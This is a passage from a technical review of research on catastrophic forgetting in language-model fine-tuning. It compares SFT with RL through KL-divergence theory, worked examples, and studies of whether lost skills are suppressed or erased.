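Here SFT matched RL on both measures with answers written by another model. The lower learning rate had failed to match the higher rate's gains in Chen and colleagues' own test, but it may have worked here because smaller batches mean more updates per pass. Much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons may therefore come from the settings the researchers chose for SFT. But careful settings did not always remove the gap. With a one-billion-parameter Llama, GRPO still learned more general knowledge and forgot less. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on legal questions, the SFT run with the best balance gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older skills.

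Joshi and colleagues also found training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model in which the gains were similar but the amount of forgetting differed greatly. If the forward-KL claim is right, the models that forgot little should have stayed closer to the starting model on new-task prompts. The paper reports no KL measurements, so we don't yet know whether they did. Joshi and colleagues regard finding a warning sign that needs no old-task data as an open problem, although forward KL is a candidate. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between forward KL and forgetting is unknown for the largest models.

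### Why movement on new prompts should harm old skills

A small KL on the old task's own prompts does guarantee little forgetting. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1,

$$|\text{change in average score}| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\Big].$$

If the divergence is 0.02 nats on every old prompt, the average score can change by at most 20 percentage points. This bound is of little use for long traces, because the divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens. At only 0.001 nats per token, a 2,000-token response reaches 2 nats, and the limit becomes 200 percentage points. A tighter version of the bound halves the limit to 100 points, but a score can't change by more than that anyway.

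More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover new-task prompts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes a similar bound to Shenfeld and colleagues, but that bound uses reverse KL on old prompts, whereas their law uses forward KL on new ones. Theory that assumes the law can't confirm it either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), for example, assumes the law to derive how much a form of self-distillation will forget.

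In principle, a model could change its answers on the new task completely and keep every old skill. In ParityMNIST, each image comes with an extra input of +1 for digits and −1 for clothing, which the network could use to keep the tasks apart, but it still forgot clothing. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a large enough model should be able to learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, and finds that forgetting also depends on model capacity, the amount of data, and the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning. The same forward KL could therefore correspond to different amounts of forgetting in different models.

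Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the connection in single training steps. They compared the direction of each update with the direction that would most increase the network's error on clothing. Steps that caused a larger KL change on digits tended to align more closely with the direction that increased clothing error. The two effects therefore tend to occur together within a step, but the researchers say they don't have a mechanism to explain why. They suggest interference between representations or limited capacity as possibilities.

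*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses a simplified model to offer one explanation of why forward KL predicts forgetting. When several answers are correct, SFT also teaches an arbitrary preference among them, such as always answering 0 for an even digit. The model fits this preference with the same weights that separate right answers from wrong ones, so the boundary between them can shift and make previously correct predictions wrong. RL with exact gradients does not create such a preference if the correct answers start out equally likely. On this account, the link exists because forward KL rises as the model learns more of these arbitrary preferences. The proof covers a linear model that outputs a single token, which is much simpler than a model that generates a reasoning trace.

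Even if forward KL predicts forgetting well, it may not predict how a model will respond to further training. Sheikh's model sharpened without repetition diverged about three-quarters as much as the drilled model, yet its reasoning survived the next stage. This does not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because they predict a stage's effect on older skills at the end of that stage, while Sheikh measured whether the newly trained skill would survive a later one.

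## Why training on a model's own answers keeps it close to where it began

Models that stay near their starting point may tend to forget less. RL keeps a model nearer to that point than SFT does because it makes the model repeat correct answers it already gives. SFT moves the model towards whichever correct answers the dataset contains, even ones it would almost never have written. The difference is easiest to calculate for a single question with four possible answers.

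### One question with four answers

Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and B and D are correct. The model is right 35% of the time.

One way to improve it is to sample many of its answers, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest. B then makes up 0.30/0.35 = 0.857 of the training data and D makes up 0.143. Another way is SFT on a dataset whose author always wrote D. Either way, a model that learns its data perfectly is always right, but the two models end up at different distances from the start. The reverse KL is

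$$0.857\,\ln\frac{0.857}{0.30} + 0.143\,\ln\frac{0.143}{0.05} = \ln\frac{1}{0.35} \approx 1.05 \text{ nats}$$

for the model trained on its own correct answers, and ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 nats for the model that always says D.

No model that is always right can be closer than 1.05 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this as Lemma 5.1. Write p for the starting model's probabilities, S for the set of correct answers and q for any distribution that contains only correct answers. Then

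$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

The last term is the same for every q, here 1.05 nats. The first term is zero only if q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as filtering does. Always answering D adds 1.95 nats because the model no longer answers B.

The table also includes a dataset in which every answer is B. Forward KL would be infinite if any answer's probability fell to zero, so the last column keeps a total probability of 1% on the answers missing from the training data, divided in their original proportions.

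| Training data | Reverse KL, nothing left on other answers | Forward KL, 1% left on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own correct answers | 1.05 | 2.35 |
| Always B | 1.20 | 2.62 |
| Always D | 3.00 | 4.18 |

SFT on the dataset where the answer is always B moves the model only slightly further than filtering does. The distance depends on which correct answers the data contain, and a dataset written by someone else can happen to match the answers the model already tends to give.

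Training on the model's own answers does not guarantee a small change. If the starting model were right only 1% of the time, reaching perfect accuracy would require a change of at least ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

### From filtering to policy gradient

RL repeats the filtering as the model changes. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a basic policy-gradient step is the same as an SFT step on the current model's correct samples. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the whole process as two alternating projections:

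$$q_t(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(S)} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \ \text{ maximises } \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_t}[\ln \pi(y)].$$

The first step filters the current model's answers, and the second fits the model to the result. They are projections because each picks the closest distribution in KL within a set. For the first step the set is P*, the distributions that contain only correct answers, and for the second it is Π, the distributions that the model can represent. Theorem 5.2 states that, under certain conditions, the process converges to

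$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This policy is the closest to the starting model, in reverse KL, of all the perfectly accurate policies the model can represent, even though the objective contains no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the four-answer example, a model that could represent any distribution would reach probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143 in one complete round.

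The theorem requires Π, the set of policies, to be an exponential family, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not meet this condition. The theorem also requires every policy in Π to give every answer some probability. A policy that is never wrong gives wrong answers zero probability, so the theorem makes sense only as a statement about a limit.

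Each round must also fit the filtered answers exactly, or with errors whose sum is finite. Real training takes one small step and then samples again, which changes the result even in the four-answer example. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer. The policy gradient raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so B's score at first rises six times as fast as D's. With very small steps, B is about 150 times as likely as D by the time the model is right 99% of the time, instead of six times as likely. Forward KL is then about 2.5 nats, which is more than the 2.35 from filtering but far below 4.18. Policy gradient may therefore not reach the closest solution, but it can still stay much closer to the starting model than SFT on badly matched data would.

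The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the best predictor of forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' small networks. Keeping the original proportions minimises both if the model can represent any distribution, but if it can represent only some, the policy that minimises one may not minimise the other. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect small shifts from RL, but the evidence that forward KL is also small comes from measurements.

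### The model's own answers or its mistakes

GRPO's smaller shifts could come from its use of the model's own answers or from its lowering the probability of wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four objectives:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled from the current model** | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
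| **Fixed in advance** | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's latest correct samples. SimPO trains the model to prefer a correct text over an incorrect one. The correct texts were the SFT targets, and the incorrect ones came from another model.

1–0 Reinforce had much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO's trade-off was similar to SFT's. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which train on the model's own samples, also reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Because 1–0 Reinforce does not penalize wrong answers, this means RL can limit forgetting without penalizing them.

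The SimPO result is harder to interpret because its wrong answers came from another model, and the model being trained may rarely have made those mistakes. Its loss also differs from SFT's in other ways. The comparison covers one model and one task, so the match between 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO is the more useful evidence.

Lai and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which depends on which questions produce an update. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps pushing it towards the target answer even if it has already mastered the question or has no chance of solving it. On this view, RL preserves old skills because it avoids updates that teach the model nothing. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) lists self-generated training data and regularisation through reward variance as separate explanations.

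Much of the restraint that Lai and colleagues describe follows from training on the model's own samples. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, GRPO makes no update, but 1–0 Reinforce raises the probability of all eight. Over many samples those changes cancel, because the model produces each answer as often as its current probabilities imply. The same would happen in the four-answer example if all four answers were correct, whereas a dataset containing only D would still push the model towards D.

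Their experiment also measured learning more than forgetting. They divided the training questions into those the starting model solved at least once and those it never solved, then trained on equal numbers of each. Training accuracy rose steadily on the solved questions but rose and then fell on the unsolved ones. Format made up a tenth of the reward, so a group of wrong answers could still produce an update if some were better formatted than others.

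Lai and colleagues then removed the questions that the model never solved, which left about half the data. Over the seven image tasks, the average fall from each task's best score grew from 2.3 points to 4.5. If the removed questions had only added noise, forgetting should have decreased or stayed the same. In a two-task sequence, the fall was 0.3 points with the filtered set and 0.8 with a random set of the same size. These results come from single runs, and Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirically motivated, without a formal proof.

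The explicit KL penalty is a weaker explanation. Lai and colleagues found that average accuracy over the seven tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, although without it they had to restart training several times during the last three tasks. Chen and colleagues found a similar balance of learning and forgetting with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

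Chen and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's way of calculating advantages was responsible, by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not use that calculation. On general knowledge, REINFORCE raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 8.6 points without reducing its average on other tasks, whereas SFT raised the score slightly more but severely reduced that average. The other comparisons provide weaker evidence. On the Countdown puzzle, for example, the same model gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, about an eighth of its gain with GRPO, so it had less opportunity to forget.

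### Covering a target or settling on part of it

Chen and colleagues offer another account, which concerns distance from a target instead of distance from the starting model. Training with a KL penalty of weight β has an ideal end point:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(model || target), with π* as the target. SFT minimises KL(target || model), with the distribution behind the dataset as the target.

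In the four-answer example, a penalty weight of 0.25 gives a target of 2.5% for A, 82.9% for B, 0.8% for C and 13.8% for D. B is still six times as likely as D because the target reweights the starting model's probabilities. At 0.05, the weight that Chen and colleagues used, the wrong answers have a combined probability of only about four in a billion, so the target is almost exactly the filtered distribution.

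The two directions of KL penalise different mistakes. KL(target || model) is large when the model rarely gives an answer that is common in the target, so minimising it makes the model cover the whole target. This is called mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. KL(model || target) is large when the model gives answers that are rare in the target, so minimising it can leave the model covering only one part of the target, which is called mode-seeking. This difference would seem to imply that RL forgets more, because a mode-seeking model could move from an old peak to a new one.

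Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated bell curves. The target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. They measured how much of each peak the model covered and stopped training when coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, the usual expectation held, and coverage of the old peak fell by 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the RL objective. A single curve can reach the new peak only by leaving the old one or stretching across both.

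The result changed when the model had two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one closer to the new peak. RL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other largely in place. SFT also took probability from the old curve, and coverage of the old peak fell by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new peak. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the two-curve model because they already have many kinds of behaviour, so RL can adapt one without taking probability from the others.

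RL's advantage in the simulation depended on the spare curve starting near the new peak. When Chen and colleagues started it further away, RL began to forget too. This matches the four-answer calculation, in which the smallest possible move is larger when the starting model is less likely to answer correctly.

Both this account and Shenfeld and colleagues' use KL, but one measures the trained model's distance from its target and the other its distance from the starting model. For RL, the two distances are closely linked. In the four-answer example, if the target is the filtered distribution, any perfectly accurate model is exactly 1.05 nats further from the starting model than from the target, so moving such a model closer to the target also moves it closer to the starting model. For instance, a model that always answers B is 0.15 nats from the target and 1.20 from the starting model. SFT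 has no such link. A model that perfectly copies the always-D dataset is 0 nats from its target but 3.00 from the starting model.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the starting model before training, then ran SFT on the correct ones. The models still forgot heavily, and on Countdown they moved hundreds of nats. Lemma 5.1 seems to imply that this one round of sampling should be enough, because the starting model's own correct answers follow the closest possible distribution, so SFT on them should barely move it.

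A probable reason is that a few samples represent the distribution poorly. With five samples per question in the four-answer example, only 17% of such questions would keep both correct answers, B and D. About 66% would keep only B, 5% only D, and 12% neither. A model that fits those samples exactly moves further than the lemma's minimum on every question that keeps only one of them. Long answers make the problem worse because almost every sample is unique, and a model can fit a unique text closely only by making it far more likely than before.

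Sheikh's experiments support this explanation, since the model trained repeatedly on the same data moved much further from its starting point than the model trained on it once. But Chen and colleagues made only two passes over their data, so repetition may not explain all of their result. Their learning rate probably contributed too.

Sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting (see the earlier comparison of SFT and RL). Fresh samples help because they reflect the model as it changes. Once the model answers a question correctly every time, training on its new answers causes no change on average, whereas training on a stored answer keeps making that answer more likely until it is almost certain. Refreshing the data once per pass is also easier to organise than sampling at every step, because developers can generate the answers in bulk and then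 train as usual.

Chen and colleagues did not try this method on Countdown, where training on answers sampled in advance had moved the models furthest. It is therefore unclear how often the data need refreshing when a task requires a large change in behaviour.

The answers also don't have to come from the model being trained. SFT on answers from an RL run causes little forgetting too, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' small networks, SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. These results suggest that sampling from the current model helps mainly because it supplies answers close to what the model already produces, and that a developer who can find such answers another way could skip the sampling.

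### Old and new behaviour as a mixture

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) develops Chen and colleagues' simulation into a set of theorems. The ideal model produces old behaviour with probability α and new behaviour with probability 1 − α. The model being trained has an old and a new component, and w is the share of its probability on the old one. The paper distinguishes two kinds of forgetting, since the model may stop producing the old behaviour, so that w falls to zero, or may keep producing it in a distorted form.

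For SFT on new data alone, Theorem 2.1 states that the loss always falls as w falls, so the best solution has no old behaviour at all. If the two behaviours never produce the same output and the model already represents the new one perfectly, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \ln\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

This is 1.39 nats when w is 0.75 and zero when w is zero. The old component is perfect throughout, but the model loses it because any probability assigned to it is unavailable for the new data. Like Uemura and Suzuki's theory of conflicting paths, this predicts that the model will lose the old component completely if training continues long enough.

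However, the old behaviour fades more slowly as training continues. When the behaviours are well separated, the gradient formula in the theorem gives approximately dw/dt = −w²(1 − w). Starting from 0.75, w falls to 0.10 after about 12 units of training time, but to 0.01 only after about 104. A short SFT stage could therefore leave a substantial part of the old behaviour in place.

By Theorem 2.2, the best solution for RL has w = α, which preserves the old behaviour in full. But the comparison with SFT is uneven, because the RL target contains the old behaviour and the SFT data do not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if a fraction of the SFT data comes from the old behaviour, the best w equals that fraction. If the RL target contained only new behaviour, its best solution would also have w = 0, since only a perfect match brings KL to zero. The theorems therefore show that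 a model keeps what its target contains, but not that reversing the direction of KL protects old behaviour that the target leaves out.

It is less clear whether a real RL target contains the old behaviour. With a KL penalty, the target is a reweighted copy of the starting model, but a small penalty weight leaves almost no probability on answers that earn no reward, as it did with answers A and C. RL also causes little forgetting in many experiments without a penalty. The mixture model has no prompts, whereas most of a language model's old skills involve prompts that do not appear in the new training. Explaining why RL preserves those skills would require a theory of how updates on one set of prompts affect behaviour on another.

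Theorem 2.3 covers distortion of the old behaviour. If the old component is already correct, RL changes it only to the extent that its outputs could be mistaken for new ones. When the target contains equal shares of both behaviours, the chance of such a mistake under the target is at most

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\delta^2/8},$$

where δ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations. The limit is about 30% at a distance of 2 and 0.6% at a distance of 6. RL should therefore disturb unrelated behaviour very little and similar behaviour more. This result relies on the old and new components having separate parameters, while a neural network uses the same weights for both.

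Sampling adds a risk that the ideal objective does not have. If only 1% of the model's outputs still show the old behaviour, a batch of 32 samples has a 72% chance of containing none, and that update is computed as if only the new behaviour existed. Replacing 10% of the samples with old examples, known as replay, reduces the chance to about 2.5%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan reweight the samples so that this replacement doesn't change the average update. Replay therefore changes the objective in SFT, but in RL it only makes the updates more reliable.

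The same analysis shows that training on a model's own answers does not always preserve its old behaviour. TTT-Discover, a method that strongly favours the highest-reward answers, can lose the old behaviour completely if its KL penalty is too weak. OAPL, which builds its target from a frozen copy of the model, can preserve only as much of the old behaviour as that copy still has. If an earlier training stage has already suppressed a skill, starting OAPL from the resulting checkpoint would not restore it.

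## Whether a forgotten skill is erased or only no longer used

A model that fails a test after further training may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill and no longer use it. The score can be the same in both cases. A few updates may restore a skill that the model has only stopped using, which makes the loss easy to repair. But later fine-tuning may also bring back a dangerous ability that a developer trained the model not to use, so a failed test doesn't prove that the ability is gone.

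Researchers can look for a suppressed skill by prompting or forcing the old behaviour, for example by opening the reasoning block for the model. They can also retrain the model briefly and compare its progress with a control model that never had the skill. Or they can check whether the model's hidden states contain the information the skill needs, often by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to extract it.

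Failing to find a skill is weak evidence that it was erased. Sheikh had decided in advance to count the drilled model's reasoning as lost if at least half of its extra loss remained after the "Wait" prompts. More than half remained, but five updates of reasoning training then recovered nearly all of it. Probes have the opposite weakness, since they can find information that the model no longer uses.

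### Early evidence from counting and stories

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan (2023) argued that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from the prompt, so a different prompt can restore an ability that seemed lost. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for suppressed abilities inside small transformers.

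Jain and colleagues trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred once more than a, so the model could count a and add one. It then failed when asked to count a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. The researchers call such a small addition to the model a wrapper, because it changes how the model uses an ability it still has.

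Retraining gave a less striking result in this case. The model needed about 3,000 updates to count "a" perfectly again, while a control that had learned to count "b" from the start needed about 4,500 and a higher learning rate. When "b" had been common in the original training, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 updates. Higher learning rates during fine-tuning altered the old ability more, so the wrapper explanation works best when the learning rate is low.

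The researchers then trained models to write short stories and removed their habit of including a plot twist. After one removal method, the model included twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model never trained on them. After 30 updates on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the published shares are multiples of one-sixteenth, so they may come from only 16 stories each. The training loss is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 updates, it fell to a level for the models that had once written twists that the control models never reached.

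### Reasoning models that stop writing traces

Twist and colleagues studied what they call reasoning-trace collapse, in which a reasoning model progressively loses its ability to produce valid traces during fine-tuning. They count a trace as valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer, even if it is incorrect.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA for three passes over chemistry questions. The target answers included short explanations but no marked reasoning traces. Chat software represents a missing trace with either an empty reasoning block or no block. The table shows the share of responses with a valid trace after training in each model's default format.

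| Model | Chemistry (trained) | GSM8K (not trained) | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% | Empty or missing |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0% | 58% | Empty or missing |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% | Empty or missing |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% | Truncated |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces on chemistry while their accuracy there rose to between 50% and 57%. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy was 80%, but it was 98% among responses with a valid trace. The accuracy p of the other responses follows from

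$$0.80 = 0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40\,p, \qquad p \approx 0.53.$$

The model may have kept writing traces mainly for easier questions, so this gap doesn't measure how much a trace helps. Still, 98% accuracy is hard to explain if fine-tuning erased the model's ability to solve such problems.

Opening the reasoning block is not always enough to restore a valid trace. Olmo-3-7B's prompt format already opens the block, yet more than half of the model's GSM8K traces were invalid. Most of the truncated ones ended before the length limit, so in those cases the model stopped without finishing its reasoning.

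Singh and colleagues found that answers became more accurate during their RL runs, while fewer traces were both factually correct and complete. They counted a trace as incomplete if it skipped a step, so some of this decline may come from models leaving out steps they could still carry out.

Twist and colleagues tested three remedies. Two of them, called masked-think and response-only, put an empty reasoning block in the training text but exclude it from the loss, so training no longer teaches the model to leave its reasoning empty. Response-only also excludes the prompt from the loss. The third adds reasoning traces written by GPT-5-mini.

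For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, all three kept the share of valid traces high on GSM8K and programming problems, and preserved many more valid traces on chemistry than ordinary fine-tuning did. The other two models responded less predictably. The table gives the percentage of valid traces after training.

| Training format | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chemistry | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 0 | 45 |
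| Empty block, included in the loss | 71 | 80 |
| Masked-think | 62 | 69 |
| Response-only | 54 | 53 |
| GPT-5-mini traces | near 100 | 22 |

For these two models, adding the empty block preserved more valid traces than either form of masking, so the benefit of masking may come from the change of format. Each result averages two training runs tested on 256 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. The rates also don't indicate whether a collapsed model would recover as quickly as Sheikh's did.

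### Old facts hidden by a shared shift

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) treats performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge. It attributes many sudden drops in performance to lost alignment and calls them spurious forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces one way this can happen.

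In one experiment, a transformer learned about invented people in two groups, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. It then trained on new people whose details all came from B's lists. Its recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered while it was still training only on the new people, and then slowly declined.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's answer scores for each old fact a:

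$$z_a(t) = z_a(0) + c(t) + v_a(t).$$

Here z is the list of scores at training time t, c is the average change over all of A's facts of the same kind, and v is the change specific to one fact. Suppose the correct city has a score of 5, another city on A's list has 3 and the best city on B's list has 2. If the shared change adds 4 to every city on B's list, B's best city rises to 6 and the model gives the wrong answer, but the correct city still ranks first on A's list. When the researchers subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

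The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. In a simplified model, the size s of the shared shift grows or shrinks with the sign of

$$\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}},$$

where σ is the size of the part of the hidden state that is specific to each new fact. The two γ terms measure how far the shared and individual parts favour the correct answers to the new facts. At first the individual parts point to wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows, which drowns them out. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, γ_individual becomes positive and training reverses the shift.

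Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with one billion parameters. Recall of old facts recovered during training when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it never recovered when they were real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The product results show that a loss can last throughout training and still be mostly suppression rather than erasure.

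The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned those facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version had at the same accuracy on new facts. The edit therefore did more than undo the fine-tuning. These experiments cover short factual answers in one pretrained model, so it's unclear whether a single direction could also restore a long chain of reasoning.

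### Fast suppression and slow loss

Suppression can turn into erasure if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with several expansion rules for each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of those rules.

The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their own text. But when a prompt contained those rules, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. That ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training.

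Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the two losses to different parts of the weight updates. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. After t updates, the total movement is approximately

$$\eta t \ \text{ if the updates agree}, \qquad \eta\sqrt{t} \ \text{ if their directions are random.}$$

Moving a weight a given distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η if the updates are consistent, where η is the learning rate, and to 1/η² if they are random. In experiments at three learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η, and the time to erasure, meaning the loss of internal representations, scaled as 1/η². A learning rate ten times lower would therefore delay suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold.

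A second experiment, which changed the loss so that training stopped pushing down tokens that were already unlikely, supports this account. The models' use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed at the same pace as before. Accumulated noise in the updates therefore explains that decay better than continued suppression does.

Keeping the weights near their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights towards zero, could speed up the loss, but its effect accumulates over about 1/(ηλ) updates, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, that is a million updates, far more than in the reasoning runs described earlier.

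The gap between when a model stops using a skill and when it starts to lose it can be much shorter in natural language. When an eight-layer model trained on English and French was fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped producing French well before 100 updates, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. The model recovered immediately if French training resumed before that point, but relearned French much less readily afterwards. Two Qwen2.5-Coder models showed a similar separation only in some cases, so there is no general number of updates after which a suppressed skill is lost.

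*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also finds that the learning rate matters when researchers deliberately train knowledge out of a model. Test scores could collapse at both low and high rates, but relearning restored them only after milder training. Large shifts in the hidden states, measured before relearning began, predicted poor recovery. Huan and colleagues consider a similar measure of shift sensitive to changes that affect performance, but in their results it did not track how much skill the models lost on non-reasoning tests. Such measures may be more useful for predicting whether a model can recover a skill than for measuring how much of it is currently lost.

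*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on unrelated examples can bring back an erased concept, because the new updates can reverse the weight changes that removed it.

### Attention heads after SFT and RL

If SFT forgets more than RL, it may also damage more of the components behind a skill. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. They looked for circuits, here meaning groups of attention heads that together produce an answer. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text.)

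To find a circuit, the researchers altered a chemistry question, for example by swapping the answer key. They then copied the outputs of selected heads from the altered question into the original and searched for a small set that changed the answer. Each head h received a mask value m between 0 and 1, with a high value for heads in the circuit. They call a head vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta,$$

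where δ is a chosen margin. This definition compares the two trained models and leaves out the starting model. A head that RL had newly recruited would count as vulnerable to SFT even if the starting model never used it.

The overlap with the starting model's circuit is easier to interpret:

| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of the original circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 297 of 576 | 100% |
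| After SFT | about 265 | 52% |
| After RL | about 296 | 68% |

SFT dropped heads in every layer, especially in the middle and later ones. But these circuits contain about half of all heads, so even randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes would overlap with the original by 46% for SFT and 51% for RL. The SFT overlap is only six percentage points above chance. Either SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search picks many heads more or less arbitrarily. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would help distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues report no such check.

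The study also provides little evidence about forgetting. The circuits answer chemistry questions from the new task, and the paper reports no scores for the older skills it says RL preserved. According to the method section, the RL model is trained from the SFT model, so the study compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. But elsewhere the paper describes both as starting with the original circuit intact.

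Rojas Nunez and colleagues also report that the RL model had the larger KL divergence from the starting model, which seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' law. However, they measured the divergence on prompts for older tasks, while the law uses prompts from the new task, so the result does not directly test it.

Changing a model's weights and observing the effect gives stronger evidence about where a loss occurs. For example, Zhou and colleagues restored a hybrid model's old attention weights, which improved its long-range retrieval.

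*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examined the updates during RL on a sequence of reasoning tasks. On average, the gradients of different tasks pointed partly in the same direction, so training on one could help maintain another. In one example, a model learned to solve a water-jug puzzle and still solved it at the end of the sequence, with shorter reasoning. This fits the idea that the tasks share reasoning skills, although some pairs of tasks may still conflict.

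### Full fine-tuning and very long training

The evidence that reasoning is suppressed rather than erased is strongest after short training with LoRA, the method used by Sheikh and by Twist and colleagues. Removing the LoRA adapter restores the starting model and all its abilities. Recovery is not guaranteed after full fine-tuning, and it remains unclear how it would depend on model size and learning rate.

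Both Palit and colleagues and Luo, Lee and colleagues studied changes to a model's weights, but their results concern facts, grammar and language. Slow erosion might harm long reasoning more than it harms these abilities, because errors can accumulate across steps. If a solution needs 50 steps, lowering the success rate of each step from 99% to 98% lowers the success rate of the whole solution from about 61% to 36%. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the actual effect could be smaller.

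The effect of very long RL is also uncertain, since Luo, Lee and colleagues studied only SFT. RL usually runs at lower learning rates, which would delay erosion if the same scaling applied, but its updates depend on sampled answers and may be noisier. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a model stopped solving 33 problems during the RL run, and the skills they required could have been erased or only no longer used. Even after 320 failed attempts at a problem, we can't tell whether a little retraining would bring the solution back.

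## Updating a reasoning model while keeping its earlier skills

A developer with new reasoning data can train the current model further, retrain an earlier checkpoint on the old and new data together, or train a separate specialist and combine it with the current model.

| Route | Old data | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the current model further | None, or a sample for replay | Lowest | Earlier skills weaken |
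| Retrain an earlier checkpoint on everything | All of it | Highest | Later stages need repeating and may turn out differently |
| Train a specialist and merge the weights | None | Specialist training | The merged model is worse than either original |
| Train a specialist and distil it | Prompts only | Specialist training and sampling | The current model learns only part of the skill |

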